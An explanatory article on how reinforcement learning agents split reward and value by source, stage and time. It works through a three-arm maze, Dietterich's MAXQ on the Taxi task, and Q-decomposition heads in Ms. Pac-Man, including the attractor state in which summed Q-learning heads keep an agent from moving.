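# How reinforcement learning agents use state and event abstraction to split reward into sources

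## Background: splitting reward and value into parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After every action the agent receives a single number. Often that number is a sum, such as points for eating pellets and a penalty for touching a ghost in Pac-Man, or a taxi fare minus the cost of fuel. An agent that receives only the sum has to separate these sources of reward from experience. If it can estimate the future reward from each source separately, each estimate may depend on less information, and a person inspecting the agent can check whether it turned left to reach the pellets or to get away from the ghost.

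The usual statement of a reinforcement learning problem does not specify how reward splits into parts, so either a designer supplies the split or the agent has to discover it. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such knowledge side information, meaning anything known about a problem beyond what its definition requires.

### The Markov decision process

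Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

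Suppose a maze has three arms, A, B and C, that meet at a centre. Each arm is two cells long, with a fruit worth 1 in its last cell. The agent starts at the centre, moves one cell per step and eats a fruit on reaching it. The state has to record which fruits are left as well as the agent's position, because reaching the end of arm A brings a reward of 1 on the first visit and nothing on the second. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when an environment is not Markov, one can typically fix this in the same way, by adding some recent history to the state.

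A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for behaviour that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted total:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A reward on step $k$ therefore has weight $\gamma^{k-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fruit eaten on step 2 counts for 0.9 and a fruit eaten on step 10 for 0.387. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on:

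$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

An agent that knows the Q-values of its actions can choose the action with the highest Q-value. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and $Q^*$ denotes its Q-values.

In reinforcement learning the agent doesn't know $P$ and $R$, so it can't compute all this by planning and has to estimate it instead. The classic method, Q-learning, keeps one estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest current estimate in the next state.

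### Sources, state abstractions and events

A reward source is a kind of event, object or group of state variables to which a designer or an algorithm assigns a share of the total reward. In the maze, each fruit can be a source. Each source's share is its component reward, and the component rewards add up to the total. A value head is the part of an agent that estimates future reward from a single source. An aggregator is the rule that combines the heads' estimates into one choice of action, usually by adding them.

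A head saves effort only if it can treat many situations alike, and there are two things it can lump together.

A state abstraction is a mapping $\phi$ that groups states whose differences do not matter for the purpose at hand. In Abel's example, an agent is in a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. Its state is a pair of coordinates, but its sideways position does not affect its distance to the exit, so $\phi$ can drop that coordinate. For a hallway 5 cells wide and 40 long, this reduces the number of states from 200 to 40.

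Under that definition, which states can be merged depends on the purpose at hand. Abel reviews a ranking of abstractions by strictness. The strictest type merges two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same merged groups with the same probabilities. The loosest merges them whenever the same action is best in both. The strictest type always preserves the optimal policy, while the loosest sometimes loses it. More states can be merged when the purpose is to predict one component reward, because whether the next step brings fruit A doesn't depend on whether B and C are still there.

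The agent can also group transitions into events. An event is a class of transitions treated as the same occurrence, such as "picked up the key", regardless of where the agent stood or what else was happening. A labelling function identifies which events occurred in a given transition. *Language for Description of Worlds* (2020) traces the term in AI to Xi-Ren Cao and gives a 2008 definition by Cao and Junyu Zhang, in which an event is a set of pairs of consecutive states. The paper objects that this definition ties the event to one model of the world. The maze illustrates the problem, since what counts as an event under this definition depends on what the state records. If the state holds only the agent's position, the first and second arrivals at the end of arm A are the same pair of states, so no set of pairs can pick out "ate fruit A".

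### Why the parts add up

Suppose the total reward is a sum of component rewards, $R = \sum_i R_i$. Fix a policy, and let $Q_i^\pi$ be the expected discounted total of component $i$ alone while the agent follows that policy. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves a slightly more general version, with a weight on each component. The proof uses only the linearity of expectation, the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The identity therefore holds even when the sources depend on or interfere with each other.

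Matrix notation makes the role of the fixed policy plain. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write all the Q-values as one vector:

$$Q = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} R$$

The matrix depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the reward, so under a fixed policy, adding two reward vectors adds their Q-vectors. Optimal values don't generally add this way, because they involve a maximum over policies, and the maximum of a sum is not generally the sum of the maxima.

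Events give the same identity a more useful form. Let $r_e$ be the reward for one occurrence of event $e$, and let $N_e^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of occurrences:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_e r_e\, N_e^\pi(s,a), \qquad N_e^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1}\, \mathbf{1}\{e \text{ occurs on step } k\}\Big]$$

This requires every occurrence of an event to bring the same reward, so keys that bring different rewards have to be separate events. Methods based on successor features use the fact that the counts $N_e$ contain no rewards.

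The agent in the maze now follows the policy "A, then B, then C". It eats A on step 2, walks back through the centre to reach B on step 6, and gets to C on step 10. The middle column below gives the three terms. The right-hand column shows what happens if the agent first steps into arm B and then reverts to the policy, which turns it round and adds two steps.

| Source | First step towards A | First step towards B |
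|---|---|---|
| Fruit A | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| Fruit B | 0.590 | 0.478 |
| Fruit C | 0.387 | 0.314 |
| Q-value (from unrounded terms) | 1.878 | 1.521 |

Suppose fruit B were worth 3 instead of 1. The discounted counts would stay the same, and the old policy's value would become 0.900 + 3 × 0.590 + 0.387, or about 3.06. That policy would no longer be a good one, because going to B first would yield about 3.68. Linearity lets us compute a policy's exact value under new rewards without further learning, but it does not determine which policy to prefer.

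The identity also holds for more than one split. If we add 1 per step to fruit A's component reward forever and subtract 1 per step from fruit B's, the total reward is unchanged, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the head for A now outputs 10.9 and the head for B outputs −9.4. Anyone interpreting the heads therefore needs some further reason to believe in the split.

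### Factored states and coupled values

Splitting value into heads does not by itself make any head simple, because each $Q_i$ may still depend on the whole state, and there can be very many states. A factored state is a list of variables, such as the agent's position plus one yes-or-no entry per fruit. In a factored MDP, each variable's next setting depends directly on only a few current variables, and the reward is often a sum of terms that each involve only a few. One might expect the value heads to involve only a few variables too.

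Even when the reward splits neatly into parts, the value of each part usually depends on much more of the state than its reward does. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of an administrator who looks after a network of computers and earns money at each step for every working machine, so the reward has one term per machine. In a one-way ring of four, a working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if the neighbour before it works, and 0.475 if that neighbour has failed. Machine 4's reward on the next step therefore depends on machines 3 and 4. Its reward one step later also depends on machine 2, which affects machine 3, and the step after that adds machine 1. A value head that predicts only machine 4's future reward therefore needs the state of the whole ring as input. A ring of $m$ machines has $2^m$ states, which is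 over a trillion for forty machines.

Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, state the general rule that the value function eventually depends on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly.

Cutting the cables between the machines would not fully fix this, because the administrator can reboot only one machine per step. Even if the machines no longer affected each other directly, the policy would still link them, since whether it reboots machine 4 depends on the condition of the others.

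The same problem occurs in the maze, which is small enough to check by hand. Fruit C's reward depends only on the agent's position and whether C is still there. Suppose the agent is at the centre and C is uneaten. If A and B are both gone, the agent goes straight to C, and the head for C should output 0.900. The correct value is 0.590 if only A is gone and 0.387 if both remain. Neither fruit physically affects C, but a head that ignored A and B would have to output the same value in all three cases.

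Approximating a value function as a sum of parts can be very useful even when it doesn't separate exactly. Koller and Parr argued in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* that in many structured problems the value function is nearly additive, so a sum of small functions fits it closely. Guestrin and colleagues built planning algorithms on that idea and ran them on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

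An approximate sum can also mislead. Koller and Parr's 2013 paper has a chain of four states in which the two middle states each bring a reward of 1. They approximated the value of the policy "always go right" with a sum of three simple functions of position, giving the most weight to the states that policy visits most. The approximation wrongly ranked the leftmost state above its neighbour. The policy then switched to "always go left", back to "always go right", and so on without end. Giving all four states equal weight led to the optimal policy within two rounds. The parts in this example are not reward sources, but a sum over reward sources carries the same risk of being accurate in the states the agent usually visits and leading to bad choices elsewhere.

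### When each part can ignore the rest

Tang and colleagues give sufficient conditions for an exact split into small parts. Their setting is medical, and an action is a combination of sub-actions, such as a dose of fluids together with a dose of a drug. Their parts therefore belong to sub-actions rather than to reward sources as such, although the reward has to divide along the same lines. Suppose each sub-action $a_d$ has its own state abstraction $z_d = \phi_d(s)$. The conditions are:

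- The transitions factor. The probability of the next combination of abstract states is a product of terms $p_d(z_d' \mid z_d, a_d)$.
- The reward is a sum of terms $r_d(z_d, a_d)$.
- The policy factors. It chooses each sub-action independently, with probability $\pi_d(a_d \mid z_d)$.

Then $Q^\pi(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_d q_d(s, a_d)$ exactly, and the proof shows that each $q_d$ needs only its own $z_d$. The proof is by induction on $h$, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For $h = 1$, Q is the reward, which splits by assumption. If Q splits for $h$ steps, it also splits for $h+1$, because averaging over a factored policy and factored transitions keeps the terms separate.

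The conditions in effect describe several small MDPs running side by side. They hold if the maze has three walkers, one per arm. Each walker then earns 0.9, for a total of 2.7, and each head's value can be calculated without considering the other two arms. With one walker, a step towards A is a step away from B, and the best total is 1.878. If each head's value is calculated using the best policy for its own fruit, the sum is still 2.7. This overestimate matters in Ms. Pac-Man.

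None of the three conditions is necessary. Tang and colleagues construct a small MDP that violates all of them and still has Q-values that split exactly, but the split depends on a numerical coincidence. Where the factored version would give a reward of 1 and move to the next state, theirs stays in the same state and gives a reward of $1-\gamma$ at every step forever, which sums to 1 after discounting. Such coincidences are a poor basis for design, and checking the necessary condition they derive requires already knowing the full MDP.

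Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) use a weaker and more common notion of factoring in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*. They call transitions perfectly factorisable when each group of variables has its own transition rule that depends on only some of the current variables and sub-actions, which may include variables from other groups. The computer ring meets this definition, but its values are still coupled. Lu and colleagues consider even this definition too restrictive for many real problems, and develop algorithms that tolerate an approximate factorisation.

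Whether an inexact split helps seems to depend mostly on the amount of data. Tang and colleagues tested theirs on a simulator of patients with sepsis and three yes-or-no treatments: antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The conditions for an exact split held only in part, since antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure. When trained on fewer than about 5,000 episodes of random treatment, the split method beat a standard one that treats all eight combinations as unrelated. With more data, the standard method caught up and then did better, because extra data reduces random error but not the error from a wrong assumption. Tang and colleagues also note that the split is unsuitable for two drugs that each raise blood pressure alone but lower it in combination.

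### Three ways to divide a return

Authors use "decomposition" for at least three different operations. Adding a gate and its key to the maze shows how they differ. The gate is across arm C, and the key is in the first cell of arm A, where the agent picks it up on step 1. The route "A, then B, then C" and all its numbers stay the same.

Splitting by summand divides the reward by source. As given earlier, fruit A contributes 0.900, B 0.590 and C 0.387. For a fixed policy, this split always holds because value is linear in reward.

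Splitting by stage divides the return according to what the agent has done so far. The return up to the first fruit is 0.900. The rest of the route is worth 1.207 from that point, or 0.978 after two steps of discounting, so the two stages again add up to 1.878. Several sources can contribute reward in one stage, and the same source can contribute in more than one. This kind of split needs a memory of progress, because the mouth of arm C is promising only for an agent that has the key. MAXQ divides value in this way, and Abel describes it as breaking a value function down over a hierarchy of subtasks.

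Splitting by time means crediting a reward to the earlier steps that made it possible. The agent gets fruit C on step 10, but could not have done so without the key on step 1. An algorithm might therefore move C's whole contribution back and credit the agent with 0.387 on step 1, which leaves the return from the start unchanged. But the walk down arm C was just as necessary as the key. How much credit each step deserves depends on cause and effect and can't be determined from linearity, so the algorithm has to estimate it from data or assume it.

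Splitting a return by when rewards arrive sounds similar but is much easier. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proves that value equals the sum of the expected discounted rewards at each future step, again by linearity. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the reward by summand, so a user can see which component reward the agent expects and when. In the gated maze, such a display would show fruit C's 0.387 at step 10 and nothing at step 1, when the agent picked up the key.

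## The Taxi task: subtasks that each ignore part of the state

Taxi is a small driving problem in which most decisions depend on only part of the state. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) used it to introduce MAXQ, a method that divides a task into subtasks and the value function into corresponding parts.

A taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls and four marked squares, colored red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to a marked square, possibly the same one. The taxi has to reach the passenger, pick them up, drive to the destination and put them down, which ends the episode. It has six actions: a move in each compass direction, Pickup and Putdown. Every action gives a reward of −1, a delivery gives +20, and an illegal Pickup or Putdown gives −10. Rewards are not discounted.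 The state consists of the taxi's square (25 options), the passenger's location (5, counting inside the taxi) and the destination (4), which makes 500 states.

Ordinary Q-learning, which Dietterich calls flat because it has no hierarchy, needs a table of 3,000 values, one for each combination of the 500 states and 6 actions. It can't drop any of the three state variables, because the total future reward depends on all of them.

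### Splitting the value by subtask

In MAXQ, the designer supplies a hierarchy of tasks. The top task, Root, can call Get (fetch the passenger) and Put (deliver the passenger). Get can call Navigate(t), which drives to marked square t, or the action Pickup. Put can call Navigate(t) or Putdown. Navigate can use only the four moves. Each subtask runs until it meets an ending condition set by the designer, then returns control to its caller, like a subroutine. The agent learns which action or subtask to call in each situation.

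Let $i$ be a subtask and $a$ something it can call, either a single action or another subtask. Then

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ is running. $C(i,s,a)$, the completion function, is the expected reward from the moment $a$ finishes until $i$ finishes. For a single action, $V$ is the expected immediate reward. For a subtask, $V(i,s)$ is the Q-value of the action or subtask its policy calls in state $s$, which splits into a $V$ and a $C$ one level down. The agent therefore only has to store the completion functions and the immediate rewards of the six actions.

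Take a state in which the taxi is one square south of red, the passenger is at red, and the destination is blue. Under the optimal policy, Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(red), and Navigate calls North. The value of the state is the sum of four stored numbers:

| Stored term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | The move onto red | −1 |
| C(Navigate(red), s, North) | The rest of the drive to red | 0 |
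| C(Get, s, Navigate(red)) | Pickup | −1 |
| C(Root, s, Get) | Seven moves, Putdown and the fare | 12 |
| Total | | 10 |

This splits the reward by stage. One term combines the fare with the penalties for eight of the ten actions, whereas a split by source would give 20 for the fare and −10 for the ten actions.

To learn a completion function, the agent runs the called subtask to its end and observes the resulting state. It then moves $C(i,s,a)$ a little towards its current estimate of the reward it can still collect within task $i$ from that state.

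### What each subtask can ignore

The split on its own makes the tables bigger. If every term depends on the full state, the six actions need 500 values each, or 3,000. Root, Get and Put can each call two subtasks or actions, which adds another 3,000. Navigate has four moves and four possible targets, so it needs 4 × 4 × 500 = 8,000. The total is 14,000, more than four times the size of the flat table.

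Dietterich gives five conditions under which a term can safely ignore part of the state. One is max node irrelevance, where a "Max node" is a subtask's place in the hierarchy. Under this condition, a subtask can ignore a variable that doesn't affect its rewards, when it ends, or how the other variables change, as long as the same is true of everything the subtask calls. Navigate can ignore the passenger and the destination because neither affects the drive to a given square. That reduces its 8,000 values to 400, one for each combination of move, target and square.

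Leaf irrelevance applies to single actions and requires only that the expected immediate reward be the same whatever values the ignored variables take. The reward for a move is always −1, so each of the four moves needs one stored number instead of 500. Pickup and Putdown need two each, one for legal and one for illegal use.

Result distribution irrelevance applies to subtasks that Dietterich calls funnels, which start from many states and end in few. Wherever the taxi starts, Get ends with the taxi on the passenger's square and the passenger aboard. The reward still to be earned after Get therefore depends only on the passenger's starting location and destination, which gives 16 combinations instead of 500 states.

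The last two conditions remove entries entirely. Under the termination condition, a subtask that always completes its caller has a completion value of zero. Put always completes Root because delivering the passenger ends the whole task. Shielding removes entries for states in which a subtask can't run, and Put can't run while the passenger is outside the taxi. With both conditions, Root needs no stored values for Put.

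| Stored values | Without abstraction | With abstraction | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the four moves | 2,000 | 4 | Leaf irrelevance |
| Rewards of Pickup and Putdown | 1,000 | 4 | Leaf irrelevance |
| Completing Navigate | 8,000 | 400 | Max node irrelevance |
| Completing Get | 1,000 | 104 | Max node and result distribution irrelevance |
| Completing Put | 1,000 | 104 | Max node and result distribution irrelevance |
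| Completing Root after Get | 500 | 16 | Result distribution irrelevance |
| Completing Root after Put | 500 | 0 | Termination and shielding |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

The funnel condition usually fails with discounting. The taxi still ends Get in the same place, but the number of steps it takes depends on where it started, and later rewards shrink with every step. In the worked example, the rest of the task after Get is worth 12 from any starting square without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth 3.87 when Get ends. Discounted back to the start of Get, that is 3.14 if Get takes two steps and 1.85 if it takes seven. Keeping track of the taxi's square would take as many as 400 entries instead of 16. Dietterich concludes that MAXQ is less effective with discounting.

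### How much faster the agent learns

Dietterich ran the learning experiments on a harder "fickle" version of Taxi. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and driven one square, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. Dietterich tuned the settings separately for each method and averaged the results over 100 runs.

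Every version of MAXQ did better than flat Q-learning at the start, because the hierarchy rules out silly actions such as trying to put down a passenger mid-drive. But without state abstraction, MAXQ converged more slowly than flat Q-learning. With abstraction, it reached the best performance the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, while flat Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to reach the same level.

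Results were less uniform in two mazes. In one, from Leslie Kaelbling, the agent has to reach a random goal among 100 squares by way of landmarks. With state abstraction, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning, but without it MAXQ was much slower. The other maze, from Ron Parr, has almost no irrelevant variables. MAXQ stored 52,043 values there, compared with fewer than 16,704 for the flat method, yet learned about ten times faster. The two methods explored differently in that test, so the factor of ten doesn't cleanly measure MAXQ's advantage, but it suggests that restricting what the agent can try sometimes helps more than reducing the number of values it stores.

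### Recursive optimality and its price

Flat Q-learning eventually overtook the hierarchical agent in the fickle Taxi, because the hierarchical agent was committed to finishing its current drive and so responded slowly when the passenger changed destination. Dietterich's remedy is to learn with the hierarchy, then gradually shift to returning to Root after every action and picking the best path down through the hierarchy again. Performance dipped during this shift and then reached the true optimum.

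MAXQ can also fall short of the best policy its hierarchy permits. It converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of the subtasks below it, but doesn't account for what happens after the subtask ends. Dietterich's example is a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. The subtask Exit ends at either door, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. If it starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper, it reaches the goal in 8 moves, although going through the upper door would take only 6.

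A designer who knows the right numbers can fix this with pseudo-rewards, which are extra rewards for ending a subtask in particular states. Here they would be −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower. MAXQ keeps a second completion function that includes the pseudo-rewards and uses it only to choose actions inside the subtask, so they don't distort the values the caller receives. But guessing the right pseudo-rewards means guessing part of the optimal value function. Carelessly defined subtasks can also cause worse problems than a few wasted moves. For example, if the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends successfully whenever the robot leaves that room, the robot may walk back and forth through a door forever.

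The benefit is that Exit's table can leave out the goal's position. An agent that always chose the best door for the current goal would have to include that position and couldn't reuse one exit policy for every goal. Dietterich considers this a direct trade-off and argues for starting with the independent subtasks because abstraction speeds up learning so much.

### The fuel tank

Dietterich then changes the task in a way that breaks the abstraction. The taxi now has a fuel tank, and each move uses one unit of fuel. If the taxi runs out of fuel before the delivery, the agent receives −20 and the trial ends. The taxi can refuel at a filling station, so the hierarchy gains a Refuel subtask. Root can call Refuel, which uses Navigate to drive to the station.

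Navigate cannot predict its reward without knowing the fuel level, even though the way to the blue square is the same on a full tank as on a nearly empty one and Root decides when to refuel. In MAXQ, all reward enters through the single actions at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the −20 penalty for running out of fuel comes during a move. The same move from the same square usually gives a reward of −1, but it gives −21 when the tank runs out. Navigate's tables have no fuel variable, so they cannot predict when the penalty will come. If one in twenty moves from some square ended with an empty tank, the learned reward for that move would settle at about −2, which is wrong for both a full tank and an empty one. The agent might even learn to detour around squares where it had happened to run out.

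One way out is to put fuel back into every table, which gives up most of the savings. Dietterich instead has the designer split the reward,

$$R(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i R(i, s' \mid s,a),$$

where $R(i, \cdot)$ is the part that subtask $i$ has to account for. The moves keep their cost of 1, and Root takes the −20. Navigate can then ignore fuel again, while Root, whose tables do include fuel, learns when to call Refuel. Dietterich calls the general difficulty the hierarchical credit assignment problem.

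Whether a table can safely ignore a variable therefore depends on which part of the reward it has to predict. Fuel is irrelevant to the component "cost of moving" but essential to the component "running dry". A table trained on the sum of the two must include every variable that is relevant to either.

Even with the repair, a table without fuel can't predict when running out will end the trial and cut off the remaining penalties for driving. The repair also depends on the shortest route using the least fuel. If hills used more fuel than flat roads, Navigate would sometimes have to choose between a shorter route and one that used less fuel, and it would again need to know how much was left in the tank. Dietterich found the reward easy to divide by hand in every problem tried and left dividing it automatically to future research. Later work on Atari games took up that problem.

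### Passing values down the hierarchy

MAXQ's two terms count reward only until the current subtask ends. Representing all future reward exactly requires a third term, giving $Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$, where $Q_r$ is the reward while the called action or subtask runs, $Q_c$ is the reward from then until the current subtask ends, and $Q_e$ is the reward after that. MAXQ omits $Q_e$, which is why the robot takes the wrong door. Earlier methods that stored $Q_e$ found the best policy the hierarchy allows, but reward after the subtask ends can depend on nearly every variable, so the table for $Q_e$ can be enormous.

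*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) avoids storing $Q_e$. When one subtask calls another, it passes down the estimates it already has of how good each possible end state would be, and the called subtask combines them with its own probabilities of ending in each state. In the two-room example, Root would pass Exit the values −2 and −6, which a designer would otherwise have to guess as pseudo-rewards. Instead of $Q_e$, the agent has to learn where each subtask ends, which is often as simple as learning that a drive to the red square ends at that square.

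A called subtask can often ignore much of the state it receives. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares. The stock market affects the driver's future wealth, but it adds the same amount to the values of turning left and turning right, so it can't change the decision. A subtask therefore has to consider only the variables that matter to its caller and that its own choices can affect.

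The experiments used a Taxi world with a 6-by-6 grid and two waiting passengers, who differ in how much they pay. The recursively optimal learner did slightly worse than the best policy because it too readily took generous passengers to remote places, which left the taxi badly placed for the next fare. The new method avoided this and learned slightly faster than one that stored $Q_e$ directly. In another version, traffic changed after each delivery and heavy traffic meant a toll. The choice of passenger didn't affect traffic, so the agent could ignore future tolls when choosing. With this simplification, it learned as quickly as it had without tolls. Otherwise, it had trouble learning which passenger to take.

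Fuel is harder to ignore because every drive changes how much is left. Marthi and colleagues can sometimes summarise such effects in a few variables. For instance, if traffic changes at every time step, a subtask's effect on future tolls depends only on how long it takes and where it leaves the taxi. When they combined changing traffic with cliffs the taxi might fall off, they found no summary that was both compact and exact.

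### Learning what to ignore

In all of these methods, a person decides what each subtask can leave out. This is still reasonable where people understand the problem well. Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026), in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, write abstractions as logical rules. For example, one rule covers every situation in which two blocks have nothing on top of them, whichever blocks they are. On block-stacking and grid puzzles, Q-learning needed significantly fewer samples to find good policies with such rules than without them.

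*Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, 2025) presents CHiRP, a system that learns both the abstraction and the subtasks. It starts by treating all states as one. Where the errors in its value estimates vary widely within a group of states, it splits the group along one of the variables. In Taxi, the resulting abstraction distinguishes locations finely around the passenger before the pickup and around the destination afterwards. CHiRP places a boundary between two subtasks where the distinctions that matter change suddenly. It found four subtasks: drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, and drop off. This is close to Dietterich's hierarchy, except that Dietterich's agent learns to drive once and uses the skill for both trips.

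Nayyar and Srivastava tested transfer on five kinds of problem, including large versions of Taxi. In each, the agent faced 20 tasks in a row with varying starts, goals, dynamics and rewards, and a fixed limit on steps per task. A task counted as solved if the final policy reached the goal in at least 90 of 100 trials. CHiRP solved a larger share of tasks than the three other methods in every domain. The second-best method grouped states the same way but didn't reuse subtasks across tasks, so reusing them probably accounts for much of the difference. None of the other methods had a hand-written hierarchy, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent loses by having to discover its own.

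CHiRP trains each subtask with a simple reward for reaching its end and doesn't divide the task's own reward by source, so the fuel problem would presumably come back in a new form. A learned abstraction can leave out only the parts of the state that aren't needed to predict the reward. An unexplained reward of −20 makes the errors vary, and CHiRP responds to varying errors by adding distinctions, so it would tend to bring fuel into the driving subtasks.

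Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) prove a general result in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. If an abstraction preserves both a system's one-step dynamics and its outputs, such as rewards, then properties such as value functions and safety conditions carry over between the original system and the abstract version.

An abstraction that is exact for one task may still be useless on a larger one. Navigate's 400 values are correct for a 5-by-5 grid but don't cover any square outside it. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study how an agent can cope with tasks much bigger than those it trained on. Their bound on the loss in performance has two main parts, one for grouping different states together and one for how far the abstract test task differs from the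 abstract training task. Adding abstract states reduces the first part but can increase the second.

Mustakim and Lehnert's main example is a version of the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent doesn't know its position and learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. Its abstract state is a record of its last few moves and whether each took it closer. The training tasks began within 3 steps of the goal and the test tasks 50 steps away. A record of four steps worked best. With one or two steps, the agent couldn't tell which way to go. With more than four, it often had a record that had never occurred in training, and then it could only act at random. Mustakim and Lehnert chose these abstractions by hand and computed the policies by enumerating the possible records. They have shown that a small abstraction can scale up, but they haven't yet shown that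 an agent can find one.

Such compression can also make value estimates less accurate. In another of their examples, an agent walks along an endless corridor towards a reward, and the abstraction merges all the squares before the reward into one. The agent can still learn to walk the right way. But the squares have different discounted values, and a value head that used this abstraction would have to assign them all the same value.

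## Ms. Pac-Man: one value estimate for each rewarding object

A taxi carries out one subtask at a time, so MAXQ can split its values by stage. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts, and all of them can matter to the same move. Splitting the reward by source is more natural here, with one value head per object and an aggregator that turns the heads' outputs into a single move.

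Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the basic design. Each subagent has its own component reward and its own learning process. At every step it reports a Q-value for each action, and the aggregator picks the action with the largest sum. Q-values allow compromises that recommendations alone would miss. Suppose going left is worth 10 to one subagent and 0 to another, going right is worth 0 and 10, and going up is worth 9 to both. Going up has the largest sum, 18, but neither subagent would recommend it if each could recommend only its highest-valued action.

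### Sarsa heads and Q-learning heads

A head's estimate of future reward depends on what the agent does after the next step. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives component reward $r_i$ and arrives in $s'$. There are two standard ways to update head $i$:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)$$

Both updates move the head's estimate for $(s,a)$ a little towards the target shown. Sarsa uses $a'$, the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses whichever next action is best for that head alone.

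The Sarsa targets add up to $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the total reward and $Q$ is the sum of the heads. A Sarsa agent that doesn't split the reward would use the same target, so if the heads are tables over the full state, splitting the reward doesn't change what the agent does. Like ordinary Sarsa, the agent finds an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state while gradually making fewer random moves.

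With Q-learning targets, the maximizing $b$ can differ between heads. When it does, the sum of the heads' maxima is larger than the maximum of their sum; otherwise the two are equal. Each head then predicts how much of its own reward the agent would collect if it maximized only that reward from the next step on. Russell and Zimdars showed that training the heads this way can lead to a suboptimal policy.

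### The agent that stays put

As a result, an agent in the three-arm maze can get stuck and never move. Suppose all three fruits are uneaten, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the centre has a wall on its fourth side, so an agent that pushes against the wall stays in place.

With Q-learning, each head estimates the value of going straight for its own fruit after the current action. If the agent stays put for one step, it can eat any given fruit on step 3, so each head outputs $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. If it steps towards A, the head for A outputs $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent would have to come back for B or C and could not eat either before step 4, so those two heads each output $\gamma^3 = 0.729$.

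| Action at the centre | Sum of Q-learning heads | Sum of heads that evaluate "A, then B, then C" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 2.430 | 1.690 |
| Step towards A | 2.358 | 1.878 |

The Q-learning sum is highest for staying put. The agent is then in the same position on the next step, so it stays there forever and collects nothing. The right-hand column gives the correct values for an agent that follows the route after its first action, and these are higher for moving.

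Staying put wins whenever $3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Dividing by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$(2\gamma - 1)(\gamma - 1) < 0,$$

which holds for every $\gamma$ between one half and one. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the centre even pulls the agent back. If we put the agent in the first cell of arm A, one step from the fruit, the heads sum to 2.312 for eating it and 2.430 for returning to the centre.

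Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a layout with the same values. They call such a state an attractor, meaning a state in which waiting would have a higher summed value than any other action:

$$\gamma \sum_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;>\; \max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

On the right, $a$ ranges over actions other than waiting. The paper's simplest example has two goals, either of which ends the episode. If each is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the heads' values sum to 1.8 for waiting and 1 for going to a goal, although the agent can never collect more than 1. Random tie-breaking doesn't help because the two sums aren't tied. Removing the option to wait doesn't always help either, since the agent may wander around a group of such states without reaching a goal.

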